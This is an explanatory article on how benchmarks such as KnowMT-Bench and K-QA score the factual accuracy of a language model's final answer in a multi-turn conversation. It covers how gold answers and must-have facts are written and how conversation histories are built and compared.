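# Testing the factual accuracy of the last answer in a multi-turn conversation

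## What it means to test the last answer of a conversation

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text. Most people encounter them as chat assistants, with the user and the model taking turns writing messages. Researchers have mostly tested their factual knowledge with single questions. Other tests put the question at the end of a conversation and score only the reply to it. The testers then ask the model the same question without the conversation and compare the two replies.

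The comparison is worth making because a chat model does not start afresh with each message. In the usual setup, described in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the whole conversation so far, including its own replies, and writes the next reply from that text. A mistake or a useful fact in the second reply is therefore still part of the input when the model writes the fifth.

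A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), an early collection of conversational questions, uses the word in much the same way. The history is all the turns before the last question, and the model reads them before answering. The last answer is the model's reply to that question, and a last-turn test scores only this reply. Long-form question answering means answering questions that need a paragraph combining several facts rather than a name or short phrase.

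### The task in symbols

Write $M$ for the model, $q$ for the last question and $H$ for the history. In a conversation of $n$ turns, the history holds the first $n-1$ questions and the replies to them:

$$H = (q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}, a_{n-1})$$

The last answer is $a = M(H, q)$. In the single-turn condition the model gets the question alone, and its answer is $a = M(q)$. A scoring function $s$ compares either answer with the gold answer $g$, a reference text that people have written or checked from trusted sources. If higher scores are better, the measured effect of the conversation on this one question is

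$$d = s(M(H, q), g) - s(M(q), g)$$

and a negative $d$ means that the model did worse at the end of the conversation than it did without one. A single value of $d$ says little. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same input can yield a better answer on one run and a worse one on the next, and testers need many questions before a gap means much.

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines the task this way for a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring procedure) of 801 questions in medicine, finance and law. Each question comes at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. The tested model writes the earlier replies itself, though the definition also allows a history that someone else wrote in advance.

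In one of their items, the user first asks how vehicle taxation in the United Kingdom has evolved over the past century, then what the policies are today, and finally which two additional documents a person needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland, compared with other parts of the UK. In the single-turn condition, the model is given only the third question. In the multi-turn condition, it is also given the first two questions and its own replies to them, which may well run to several paragraphs. In both conditions, the scorer checks for proof of insurance and a roadworthiness certificate, or their accepted substitutes, as listed on the UK government's page *Tax your vehicle*.

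### Whether the last question needs the history

The Northern Ireland question is self-contained, meaning that a reader can understand and answer it without the earlier turns. It is not perfectly precise, because the two documents on the government page apply to taxing the vehicle at a Post Office, and the question leaves out that condition. The two lead-in questions do not supply it either.

A question is context-dependent if answering it properly requires information from earlier turns. In one of the conversations that Reddy and colleagues collected, about a story in which a woman turns 80, the questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors, then "How many?", then "Who?". "Who?" is meaningless without the earlier turns. Other cases are harder to spot. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions his girlfriend's nut allergy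 while looking for a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. The later request makes sense by itself, so a model given only that request could suggest an almond cake, which would be wrong for someone with a nut allergy.

The difference $d$ means different things for the two kinds of question. When a question is self-contained, $q$ includes everything the model needs to know about what the user wants. Earlier turns can still help, for instance by bringing up relevant facts, or they can interfere, and $M(q)$ is a fair baseline for measuring either effect. When a question is context-dependent, the history also contains information needed for the answer. Removing it makes the question harder or meaningless, and sometimes the right answer itself depends on $H$. In that case $d$ combines the benefit of the needed information with the harm from any interference, so a model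 could score higher with a cluttered history than without it even if the clutter greatly reduced its accuracy.

Huang and colleagues describe a case in which a model needs the earlier conversation but is also misled by it. A user asks for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and three turns later writes "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method. The model needs the earlier conversation to know what to replace. But with its own previous reply in the input, it carried over a setting from the old method, which caused a bug in the new code. When the researchers removed that reply, the model wrote correct code.

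To get a clean baseline, *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations in which every request is self-contained. The last request comes from an existing single-turn test, and related requests are placed before it, so a model can draw on the earlier turns for a richer reply but does not have to. A second model then judges each model's reply inside the conversation against its reply to the same request alone. If the replies inside the conversation win less than half the time, the difficulty of the request cannot be the reason, because both replies answer the same request. *TurnWise* measures general chat quality, not factual accuracy, but last-turn factuality tests use the same pairing logic.

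A question borrowed from a single-turn test is self-contained because the test's builders had to make it so. *K-QA*, by Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), draws its medical questions from real text conversations between patients and physicians. Medical professionals reviewed roughly 26,000 candidates and kept the 1,212 that stood alone. They kept "How do Genital herpes and HPV differ?" but rejected "Can this allergic reaction be related to my age?", which assumes knowledge of the patient and of earlier symptoms. For KnowMT-Bench, Chen and colleagues reused the 201 K-QA questions for which physicians had written answers. They also edited their legal and financial material so that questions stood alone, for example by adding "Hong Kong" where a question from the territory's regulator had not stated the jurisdiction. KnowMT-Bench can therefore detect whether the history helps or interferes,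 but not whether a model uses information that only the history contains.

That restriction limits how widely the results apply, because many real questions depend on earlier messages. Huang and colleagues had a language model classify user messages in two large collections of real chats, and it classified 36.4% of the messages in multi-turn conversations as self-contained. Reddy and colleagues found a similar share, 30.5%, in a hand-checked sample of 150 questions, although their questioners were paid workers discussing a set passage. If those chats are typical, a finding about self-contained questions applies directly to about a third of the messages people send mid-conversation. The share may differ in consultations about illness or tax.

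The wording of a message is also not a reliable guide to whether it depends on the earlier conversation. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compared a model's answers to the final messages of 180 real conversations with the earlier turns included, $f(P, u)$, and without them, $f(u)$. It counted a difference as material only if it could change what the user does. Tannenbaum gives "Which one would you choose?" as an example of a message that needs its history. Answers differed materially in 44.7% of cases overall, and in 31.0% of the cases where the transcript showed few signs of dependence. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the model answered only once under each condition and there was no control in which it answered the same full conversation twice. Tannenbaum also left out high-stakes medical, legal and financial requests, which are the areas KnowMT-Bench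 covers.

### The gap between older tests

Older datasets for conversational question answering have very short answers. In CoQA, two workers read the same passage and one questions the other about it. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), a "student" asks about a section of a Wikipedia article that only the "teacher" can read, and the teacher must reply by copying out a stretch of at most 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Both datasets include the text that contains the answer. They mainly test reading and working out what words like "he" or "there" refer to.

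*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, also scores only the last reply. It picks a random question from a QuAC conversation, gives the model at least two of the preceding questions with their answers, and scores the model's answer to the chosen question. In one example, from a conversation about Daffy Duck, the question is what he was like in a certain episode, and the expected answer is three adjectives. Such a short answer is unlikely to have the mixed result that is common in a paragraph, such as four facts right, one wrong and another missing.

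Datasets with paragraph-length answers, on the other hand, have not included conversations. Chen and colleagues report the figures below, with their own benchmark in the last row.

| Dataset | Source | Average turns | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Reddy and colleagues | 15.97 | 2.52 |
| QuAC | Choi and colleagues | 7.2 | 14.6 |
| K-QA | Manes and colleagues | 1 | 119.89 |
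| KnowMT-Bench | Chen and colleagues | 2.98 | about 95 |

Their wider list has eight older conversational datasets. For the six with a known answer length, the highest average is under 22 tokens.

General tests of dialogue do have several turns and long replies, but their grading is a weak check on facts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of 80 two-turn questions in which a strong language model grades the replies. Most of the questions are open-ended and have no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. Zheng and colleagues tested how this can fail with ten maths questions. Under the default instructions, the judge, GPT-4, accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20. GPT-4 is now an old model, and solving maths problems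 is different from recalling facts. Still, a judge that has no reference and shares the tested model's misconception cannot notice the error, however capable it is. Chen and colleagues give the fallibility of the judge's own knowledge as a reason for scoring against gold answers.

Sirdeshmukh and colleagues dealt with the problem differently. People wrote a yes-or-no question for each of their 273 conversations, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts, and the judge model answers it from the last reply alone. The judge's agreement with human raters was 93%, compared with 36% when it had only the raw conversation. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) applies last-reply scoring to spoken conversations. Both test whether a model remembers, follows and stays consistent with what came earlier in the conversation, and they hardly test knowledge of medicine or law.

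### What last-answer scoring gains and what it misses

The main advantage is that both conditions use the same question and gold answer. Hard questions and demanding gold answers lower the score in both conditions, so their effect largely cancels out when the two are compared. Without the single-turn condition, a low multi-turn score would be difficult to interpret, because it could reflect either the conversation or hard questions. A practical advantage is that experts need to prepare only one gold answer per conversation, even though the earlier replies differ between tested models.

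When only the last answer is tested, nobody checks the earlier replies. Based on the conversation lengths in KnowMT-Bench, each tested model writes nearly 1,600 of these replies in addition to its 801 last answers. In the vehicle-tax conversation, a model could misstate the current UK rules in its second reply and still get full marks for naming the right documents in its third, even though a real user might already have acted on the second reply.

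In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) instead start from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and have a second language model play the user and make up follow-up questions as the conversation unfolds. Outside programming, they extract checkable claims from the model's replies across the conversation and look for evidence for each. This catches early errors where they occur. But because the follow-up questions vary between conversations, there is no fixed last question with a gold answer that one could also ask in isolation.

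Scoring only the last answer can also mark a fact as missing when the model gave it in an earlier reply. This problem affects only the multi-turn condition. People in conversation avoid repeating themselves, and Choi and colleagues even count a class of questions, such as "What other acting did he do?", that ask for something not yet mentioned. Suppose a model's second reply about UK vehicle tax mentions that drivers in Northern Ireland must bring a paper insurance certificate, and its last answer covers only the other document they need. The user has both facts, but the scorer marks the certificate as missing.

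## How gold answers and must-have facts are written

The scorer decides whether to mark the insurance certificate as missing by using a list of facts that people wrote before any model answered the question. KnowMT-Bench adapted its method for making such lists from K-QA, the medical test with questions from real chats between patients and physicians. Some of the changes affect the scores.

### Three steps by physicians

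The chats took place on K Health, an online clinic, and its physicians produced the reference material. Manes and colleagues report that six physicians first wrote free-text answers to 201 of the patients' questions, and another physician reviewed the answers. The six had unlimited time and could consult medical references but not language models. They wrote for patients and avoided jargon. This step took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000, so a typical answer of some 90 words took around two hours.

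Next, six other physicians split the answers into statements. Each statement had to express one fact and make sense without the rest of the answer. GPT-4 suggested a split for every answer, and the physicians made corrections or additions for about 7% of its statements. The work produced 1,589 statements, about eight per answer, took about 30 hours and cost about $2,000.

The second group of physicians labelled each statement as must-have or nice-to-have. A must-have statement is one that a patient needs to hear for the advice to be medically adequate. A nice-to-have statement is true and useful, but an answer can leave it out. For example, when a patient asked about the itchiness of ringworm, the physicians split the answer into four statements and labelled three of them must-have. They labelled the fourth nice-to-have because it was about ringworm but not about itching. The physicians discussed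 the labels until they agreed, which took about 20 hours (about 4% of the working time) and cost $1,500. They ended up with 892 must-have and 697 nice-to-have statements.

The idea of splitting reference text into small units comes from earlier research on automatic summaries. In the pyramid method, which Manes and colleagues drew on, several people summarise the same text, and researchers give more weight to units of content that appear in more of the summaries. K-QA has only one reference answer per question, so the physicians had to judge importance directly. They had only two levels to choose from, though Manes and colleagues note that finer weights are possible.

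### What K-QA measures and what it found

K-QA has two measures. Write $a$ for the model's answer, $F$ for the must-have statements and $N$ for the nice-to-have statements. An answer entails a statement if the statement follows from it, and contradicts a statement if both cannot be true. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(a) = \frac{|\{x \in F : a \text{ entails } x\}|}{|F|}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}(a) = |\{x \in F \cup N : a \text{ contradicts } x\}|$$

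Comprehensiveness is the share of must-have statements that the answer covers. The hallucination rate counts the statements that the answer contradicts, including nice-to-have ones. A model can therefore leave out a nice-to-have fact without penalty, but it loses marks if it contradicts one.

In one simplified example, the physicians wrote that combining Buspar, an anxiety drug, with Zoloft, an antidepressant, may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. A model answered that the two drugs have no known major interactions. The answer covered none of the must-have statements and contradicted one statement, so it scored 0 on comprehensiveness and 1 on hallucination.

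The second measure gives a perfect hallucination score to an empty answer, which contradicts nothing, as Manes and colleagues point out. It also misses false claims about anything the physicians never mentioned. A model with a low rate rarely disagreed with the physicians, but it could still have made up other things.

In 2024 the best comprehensiveness score was 67.7%, from GPT-4 with a prompt that included three worked examples and asked for relevant information the patient had not requested, such as warnings for children or pregnant women. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 57.5%. Its medical knowledge was the same both times, so at least part of the shortfall arose because the plain prompt didn't specify what the physicians expected an answer to include. The longer prompt also roughly doubled the length of GPT-4's answers, from 63 to 133 words. Longer answers were not always more complete,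 however, as Google's Bard averaged 242 words, nearly three times the physicians' average, and scored 62.5%.

GPT-3.5 with the longer prompt and retrieved medical documents had the lowest hallucination rate. It contradicted about 30 of the physicians' statements over the whole test, though it also declined to answer 4% of the questions.

All of these models are now obsolete. In a later study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical residents and fellows checked GPT-4o's answers to 200 questions, half of them from K-QA. Without retrieved documents, GPT-4o covered about 60% of the must-have statements, with half marks for partial coverage. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so comparing their results does not show whether models improved.

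### How KnowMT-Bench adapted the method

K-QA's 201 answered questions make up the medical part of KnowMT-Bench. Chen and colleagues added 300 legal and 300 financial questions. Of the legal questions, 116 come from FAQs on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website, and 184 come from the policy part of FinTextQA, a collection of long answers to financial questions. The researchers dropped answers that were only a yes, a no or a short phrase. Judging by these sources, "law" in this benchmark mostly means financial regulation in the United States, the European Union and Hong Kong, so results for the legal part may not carry over to areas such as family or criminal law.

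For the financial part, Chen and colleagues collected popular finance-related search terms from Google Trends for the United States and the United Kingdom over the five years to February 2025. Six graduate students in finance or computer science then wrote questions and answers on these topics, using official websites, *Encyclopædia Britannica* and the financial reference site Investopedia. The 300 pairs took them about 80 hours, or 16 minutes each, while a K-QA physician spent two hours on an answer. The medical questions may simply be harder. A question about drug interactions can require several sources, while one government page covers all the documents needed to tax a vehicle.

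Chen and colleagues put most of their effort into the must-have facts. An open language model, Qwen2.5-32B, split the gold answers into facts, and people checked the results in two rounds. In the first round (about 200 person-hours), reviewers looked for missing information, statements that combined several claims, and unsupported content. In the second (about 100 person-hours), they checked each other's work and settled disagreements. The final list has 4,467 must-have facts, or 5.6 per question. The two rounds together took ten times as many hours as K-QA's physicians spent on splitting, and the list has not quite three times as many statements. The reviewers had backgrounds in finance or computer science, although a quarter of the questions are medical. They could check a fact against the physicians' answer, but they were less likely than physicians to notice if a small change in wording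 altered its clinical meaning.

KnowMT-Bench has no nice-to-have facts, the ones K-QA's physicians considered useful but optional. Chen and colleagues cut them from the K-QA answers and smoothed the remaining text. This makes the reference shorter and changes the scoring. If a model adds a true optional fact, K-QA doesn't penalize it, but in KnowMT-Bench the trimmed gold answer no longer supports the fact, so it lowers precision, the share of the model's statements that the gold answer supports. If the model gets the optional fact wrong, K-QA counts a contradiction, but the trimmed answer has nothing for the false statement to contradict, so it can get the same verdict as a true one.

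The legal and financial answers had no labels, so every fact in a gold answer counts as a must-have fact, and whoever wrote the answer decided what was essential. The students knew what their answers were for and had instructions to make them complete without redundant content. The regulator's staff were writing for investors and companies, so they had no reason to separate the minimum an adequate answer needs from helpful extras.

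### Two documents, four facts

For the vehicle-tax question, Chen and colleagues list four must-have facts, two for each kind of document:

1. The driver needs a paper copy of the insurance certificate.
2. The driver needs a cover note (temporary proof of insurance), as an alternative to the insurance certificate.
3. The driver needs an original MOT certificate (the MOT is the UK's regular roadworthiness test).
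4. The driver needs evidence of a temporary exemption from the test, as an alternative to the MOT certificate.

The question asks for the two documents a driver has to bring, but an answer that names just one of each kind covers only two of the four facts on this list. The table compares this list with a two-fact list that keeps each pair of alternatives together. The comparison assumes a lenient scorer that accepts a fact if the answer mentions the document.

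| What the answer tells the driver to bring | Four facts | Two facts |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance certificate and MOT certificate | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Insurance certificate or cover note, and nothing else | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| All four documents, with "or" between the alternatives | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The first two answers each get half marks under the four-fact list, even though a driver who follows the first can tax the vehicle and a driver who follows the second has to come back another day. A strict scorer might even refuse the third answer full marks, since "a certificate or a cover note" does not imply that the driver needs a certificate.

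The same list applies with and without the conversation, but the problem cancels out only if the model mentions alternatives equally often in both conditions. If the earlier turns lead it to write a longer answer, it may add the cover note and the exemption, which would double its coverage without making the advice more correct. If they lead it to write a shorter one, its coverage could halve. The effect on the average depends on how many of the 801 gold answers contain alternatives.

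K-QA's guidelines cover this case explicitly. In one example, a physician recommends treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes with either of two classes of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but not both. Manes and colleagues told annotators to keep this as a single must-have statement. If it were split in two, a model that recommended taking both would score well despite being medically wrong. So splitting up alternatives can lower the score of a correct answer, as with the vehicle documents, or raise the score of a dangerous one.

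The instructions for GPT-4 were less clear. GPT-4 was told to write a separate claim for each such option, but the template next to the instructions kept both options in one sentence. Because the physicians changed so few of GPT-4's suggestions, K-QA may also contain some alternatives split into separate claims.

The guidelines split a list into separate must-have statements when its items are critical. If a traveller to Brazil asks which vaccinations to get, each vaccine has its own statement, because each matters independently. Items that are not critical, such as suggestions for a weekly menu, go into a single nice-to-have statement. This is sensible, but a long list of important items can make up most of a question's score, and the result depends partly on which lists the annotators consider critical.

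### Who decides what is essential

For K-QA, physicians decided by discussion which statements were must-have. Nobody labelled the statements independently, so the labels can't be used to measure how often two physicians would have disagreed. Another panel could well have chosen differently, especially for warnings that apply to only a few patients.

Most medical question sets do not have such labels, and paying physicians to add them is expensive. Kim and colleagues used K-QA's labels for half of their 200 questions. The other half came from MedBullets, a set of practice questions and expert explanations for US medical licensing exams. GPT-4o split these explanations into statements and chose which were must-have. To check its choices, a medical student labelled all 293 statements from seven questions. The student and GPT-4o agreed on 80.9% of them, which leaves 56 disagreements, or an average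 of eight per question.

Some of that agreement would arise by chance, since there are only two labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kim and colleagues report a kappa of 0.554, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 57% of the statements. The observed agreement between GPT-4o and the student was a little over halfway from that level to perfect agreement. This is moderate, and the check was small, with one student and seven questions. The check also cannot show whether GPT-4o or the student was right in the 56 cases. GPT-4o was also one of the two models whose answers the study then scored. A model may tend to label as essential the kinds of facts that its own answers would include, which would raise its score.

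Evaluators of search systems faced the same issue in 2003, when the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested systems on questions that called for several facts. Its assessors wrote lists of "nuggets", facts that a reader could clearly judge to be present in or absent from a response. They called a nugget "vital" if a good response had to contain it, and "okay" if it was welcome but not necessary. K-QA uses the same two categories under different names. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) revived the method for TREC's 2024 evaluation of systems that write answers from retrieved documents, and tested how much of the assessors' work GPT-4o could do.

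On 20 topics, people wrote the nuggets from scratch, which took about 2.5 hours per topic. They produced 13.7 nuggets per topic and called 59% of them vital, close to the 56% of statements that K-QA's physicians labelled must-have. On the same topics, GPT-4o produced 18.7 nuggets per topic and called 70% of them vital, although its instructions defined "vital" in nearly the same way. People therefore listed about 8 vital nuggets per topic, and GPT-4o listed about 13. A response with only the 8 facts that people considered vital would get full marks on their list but at most about 60% on GPT-4o's. Some of the difference between the lists may come from the source documents, because people selected the relevant ones for the assessors and a language model selected them for GPT-4o.

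This matters more for ranking systems on a single topic than for ranking them by average score. On another 36 topics, assessors edited draft nuggets from GPT-4o, which took about an hour per topic, and then matched them to the responses by hand. Pradeep and colleagues compared these scores with fully automatic ones using Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated). Tau was 0.887 when systems were ranked by their average score, but averaged only 0.490 for rankings on individual topics. When they kept the assessors' nuggets and automated only the matching, the average for individual topics rose to 0.662. So a good part of the disagreement on single topics came from the nugget lists, and it mostly averaged out over many topics.

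This is reassuring if the goal is to rank systems, but less so for a last-turn test. Such a test compares a model's scores with and without the conversation, and that difference can be much smaller than the gap between a good system and a poor one. A disagreement over the list of must-have facts could therefore change the difference even if it hardly affects a ranking.

### When the conversation has narrowed the question

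The lists in K-QA and KnowMT-Bench describe a good answer to a question asked on its own. In a conversation, the user may already have said something that changes what a good answer is. In a worked example from K-QA's longer prompt, a patient asks whether the antibiotic Macrobid is safe. According to the prompt, a better answer would add that doctors do not recommend it in the last weeks of pregnancy.

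If this warning is a must-have fact and the user said two turns earlier that he is a 60-year-old man, a reply without the warning would suit him better, but the scorer would mark a fact as missing. When the same model is asked the question without the conversation, it has to allow for any patient, so it includes the warning and gets full marks. The test would record a drop in accuracy caused by the conversation, even though the model had adapted its answer to the user.

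The risk is probably low for the vehicle-tax conversation because its lead-in questions reveal nothing about the driver. It would be higher if the user had said in the first turn that the vehicle has a valid MOT certificate. The model would then have good reason to leave out the exemption, but would lose a quarter of the four-fact score for doing so.

Testers can avoid the problem by having people write the gold answer for one particular point in a conversation, much as physicians wrote scoring criteria for individual conversations in HealthBench, another medical test. *Conversational Gold* (Abbasiantaeb, Lupart et al., 2025) describes a TREC collection that does this for search assistants. It has 17 conversations averaging nearly 13 turns, each with a set of statements about the user, because the same request may call for different answers from person to person. Assessors wrote gold answers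 averaging about 104 words for 62 of the user messages. They also marked 2,279 nuggets for 79 messages by copying passages from relevant documents. Removing duplicates, such as two nuggets that said in different words that snake plants need little water, left 1,201.

These references suit the conversation better, but they make the single question a poor baseline, because a model that sees only the last message cannot tailor its answer to the user. The approach is also labour-intensive, and produced 62 gold answers, compared with 801 in KnowMT-Bench. Chen and colleagues in effect gave up some realism for a list that applies equally to both conditions. That is reasonable as long as the earlier turns stay general.

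### Facts that go out of date

Gold answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality tests and found that a considerable portion of their items were outdated. A model with newer knowledge can then lose marks for giving the correct answer, and an older model can get credit for giving one that is no longer true.

Medicine, financial regulation and tax rules change regularly, so gold answers can go out of date. K-QA's physicians had finished their answers by 2024, and the revised KnowMT-Bench uses those answers to score models from 2026. The financial answers can be rechecked because the students recorded a web address for each one. Someone could compare the vehicle-tax facts with the current government page in a few minutes. Repeating the physicians' 400 hours of work would be much harder.

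An outdated fact usually lowers the score in both conditions and has little effect on the comparison. It could matter more in the vehicle-tax conversation, because the second question there asks about current policies. If Northern Ireland stopped requiring a paper insurance certificate, a model that mentioned the change in its second reply would probably stick to it in its third and contradict the gold answer. Given the last question alone, the same model might recall only the old rule and get full marks.

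## How the earlier turns are made

A gold answer covers only the last question. To put that question at the end of a conversation, testers also need earlier questions and replies. These questions and replies can have different authors, and who writes them affects how to interpret a change in the last answer's score.

### Working backwards from the last question

For KnowMT-Bench, Chen and colleagues started from the 801 last questions and added lead-in questions to each. They based the number of turns on a public collection of logged chatbot conversations in Chinese and English. Of its knowledge-intensive conversations, 38.5% had two turns, 38.2% had three, 14.0% had four and 5.4% had five. They counted the few longer ones as five-turn conversations and roughly matched these shares, using 300 conversations with two turns, 300 with three, 120 with four and 81 with five. Three quarters of the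 last questions therefore come after only one or two earlier turns, so the results mostly describe short conversations.

Chen and colleagues took only the lengths from the logs. For the content, they designed eight patterns for two-turn conversations and ten for three-turn ones, and had Qwen2.5-32B expand each last question into a conversation that follows one of them. One pattern goes from a cause to a detail. For example, "Why did the 2008 financial crisis happen?" is followed by "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect AIG?". Others go from a definition to a detail, or from a comparison of two products to a question about one of them. The vehicle-tax conversation fits a three-turn pattern that starts with how something evolved, moves to its current state and ends with a specific point.

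The instructions to Qwen2.5-32B required it to keep the last question word for word, because the comparison with the single-turn condition depends on that. They also required the questions in a sequence to ask for completely different information. Otherwise the model being tested could copy an answer from one of its own earlier replies.

Three annotators then reviewed the drafts and checked each other's work. They rewrote sequences that repeated a question in different words, and made sure that no earlier question hinted at the answer to the last one. They also extended some sequences to four or five turns by hand.

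People who check the questions can't easily rule out leaked answers, because the model's replies do not exist yet. In one worked example from the instructions, "What kind of company is AXA?" comes before "What are the main businesses of AXA?". The gold answer to the second question lists property and casualty insurance, life insurance and savings, and asset management. A thorough reply to the first question would probably mention most of these. The model might then repeat the list in its last answer, which would raise its score, or leave out what it had already told the user, which would lower it. The benchmark may use a different lead-in for this question, but any general question about a topic carries some of this risk.

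### A naturalness check with GPT-4o

Sequences that a model drafts from patterns could easily sound artificial, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50 KnowMT-Bench conversations from 1 to 5 on logical coherence, clarity of the user's goal and naturalness of the transitions. The mean was 4.43, compared with 4.47 for StructFlowBench and 4.51 for MT-Bench-101, two other multi-turn benchmarks. KnowMT-Bench's lowest mark was 4.12, for transitions, where MT-Bench-101 got 4.50. Of the three marks, this one probably depends most on how well each question follows from what came before.

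The main weakness of the check is that GPT-4o rated conversations whose replies it had written. Chen and colleagues chose those conversations because the other two benchmarks had also used GPT-4o to generate dialogue. That makes the comparison fairer, but any bias GPT-4o has toward its own writing could have raised all three means. The comparison also included no conversations with real users, which might well score lower for coherence than scripted ones because real users change the subject and repeat questions. A mean of 4.43 therefore shows that GPT-4o judged the conversations orderly, but not that they are realistic.

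GPT-4o was also one of the stronger models in the original benchmark. If a small model misunderstands one of the scripted questions, the later ones may follow less naturally from its replies. A more convincing check would mix scripted conversations with logged ones and ask people to tell them apart.

### Who writes the replies

With a fixed history, people or another model write the earlier replies once, and every tested model reads the same ones. With a self-generated history, only the questions are the same for everyone. The tested model $M$ produces each earlier reply $a_t$ from the questions and its own replies up to that point:

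$$a_t = M(q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, q_t), \qquad t = 1, \ldots, n-1$$

In KnowMT-Bench, each model generates its own earlier replies. Chen and colleagues turned off random word choice, so each model has a single history per conversation, and they capped every reply at 1,024 tokens. A reply that reaches the cap stops there, and the unfinished text becomes part of the model's input for the next turn.

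This is closer to ordinary use, but two models no longer take the same test. Suppose model $A$ produces the history $H_A$ and model $B$ produces $H_B$. Leaving out the gold answer to keep the notation short, the difference between their scores on the last question $q$ is

$$s(A(H_A, q)) - s(B(H_B, q)) = \underbrace{[s(A(H_A, q)) - s(A(H_B, q))]}_{\text{different histories, same model}} + \underbrace{[s(A(H_B, q)) - s(B(H_B, q))]}_{\text{same history, different models}}$$

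The first bracket is what model $A$ gains or loses by reading its own replies instead of $B$'s. The second is how much better or worse $A$ does than $B$ when both read $B$'s replies. A test with self-generated histories measures only the sum. A model could score higher because it handles flawed earlier replies well, or because its own earlier replies had fewer flaws. Users benefit either way, but a developer who wants to improve the model needs to know which reason applies.

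A fixed history removes the first bracket, but the choice of history can change which model ranks higher. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) tested this with role-playing conversations. The researchers kept the user's messages and the story's events the same, and rewrote the character's earlier lines in two styles, one specific and natural, the other generic and repetitive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the well-written history and below it after the poor one.

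Part of the effect in that experiment came from the judge. When the researchers showed it the same weak continuation after each of the two histories, it gave a lower mark after the well-written history, apparently because the contrast was sharper. KnowMT-Bench avoids this problem because its scorer reads the question, the answer and the reference material but not the history. The history could still affect the ranking if it changes the answers.

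Correct replies in a fixed history can also show a model how the reference answers are worded. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compared histories containing nine models' own replies with histories containing correct ones. With three light prompts, the results were indistinguishable. With an over-specified prompt, the models' replies drifted from the reference within the first ten turns and never recovered when the history contained their own replies, but stayed steady for all 36 turns when it contained correct ones.

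The results also depended on the measure. Across all prompts, correct histories raised one measure of word overlap with the reference for all nine models, but raised another for only five. A model judge's overall rating fell slightly, and its score for freedom from hallucination fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Some of this may be because models copied phrasing from the earlier replies, which would increase word overlap without making the answers more accurate.

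### Swapping histories between models

Chen and colleagues also tested the missing combinations by giving weaker models GPT-4o's earlier replies and having them answer the last question. With these replies, the weaker models got higher factual scores, which combine coverage of the must-have facts with the share of statements that the gold answer supports. They also contradicted the gold answers less often and gave more facts in the same length.

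In the reverse setup, GPT-4o was given a history containing replies from Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o's answers became wordier and contradicted the gold answers considerably more often, but its factual score also rose. Chen and colleagues conclude that even a strong model makes more ungrounded statements without a good history. They also take the results as support for self-generated histories, because a model behaves differently when the history contains another model's replies.

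GPT-4o's factual score rose, but it should have fallen if a poor history simply made the last answer worse. Length may account for part of both changes, since a longer answer has more chances to cover a must-have fact and more chances to contradict one. The replies swapped into GPT-4o's history also differed from its own in length and style, and a model might react to that even if every fact in them were correct. Swapping histories between models that are equally accurate but write differently could help separate the effects of length and style from the effect of accuracy.

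Another option is to keep the model's own replies and edit them. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) did this in conversations where performance had already dropped. The edits changed later outcomes, but only when made at some positions in the history. Because the test conversations were selected, this shows that a model's own replies can affect later outcomes but doesn't show how often they do.

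### Adding distractions after the answer is fixed

Another way to control what the history adds is to limit the questions. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. It tests understanding of a long conversation and has little to do with factual recall. In one task, the user mentions in the second turn that there is cat hair all over the couch. More than forty turns later, the user asks for ten flowers for the living room and bedroom and suggests lilies, which are poisonous to cats. A model that has lost track of the cat will probably include them.

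Ye and colleagues first wrote each conversation with only the relevant turns, along with the correct answer and the scoring criteria. They then kept the answer and criteria fixed while inserting from 5 to more than 40 irrelevant turns, such as small talk about skincare or television. A final check was meant to ensure that no inserted turn changed the answer or gave it away. In a task about livestreaming, for example, an early message shows that the user is in seventh grade, so they rejected any insertion that implied the user was an adult.

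With this procedure, if the answer gets worse after the insertions, the reason should not be that the correct answer has changed. KnowMT-Bench also started with gold answers and added the conversations later. But its lead-in questions are about the same topic as the last question, so they are more likely to bring up part of the answer or to change what a user would want to hear. Small talk is easier to keep neutral, but a person asking a tax adviser for help is unlikely to make small talk for forty turns.

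Ye and colleagues picked the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates, partly because they were difficult and separated strong models from weak ones. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its replies. Because of the selection, this figure is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary long conversations.

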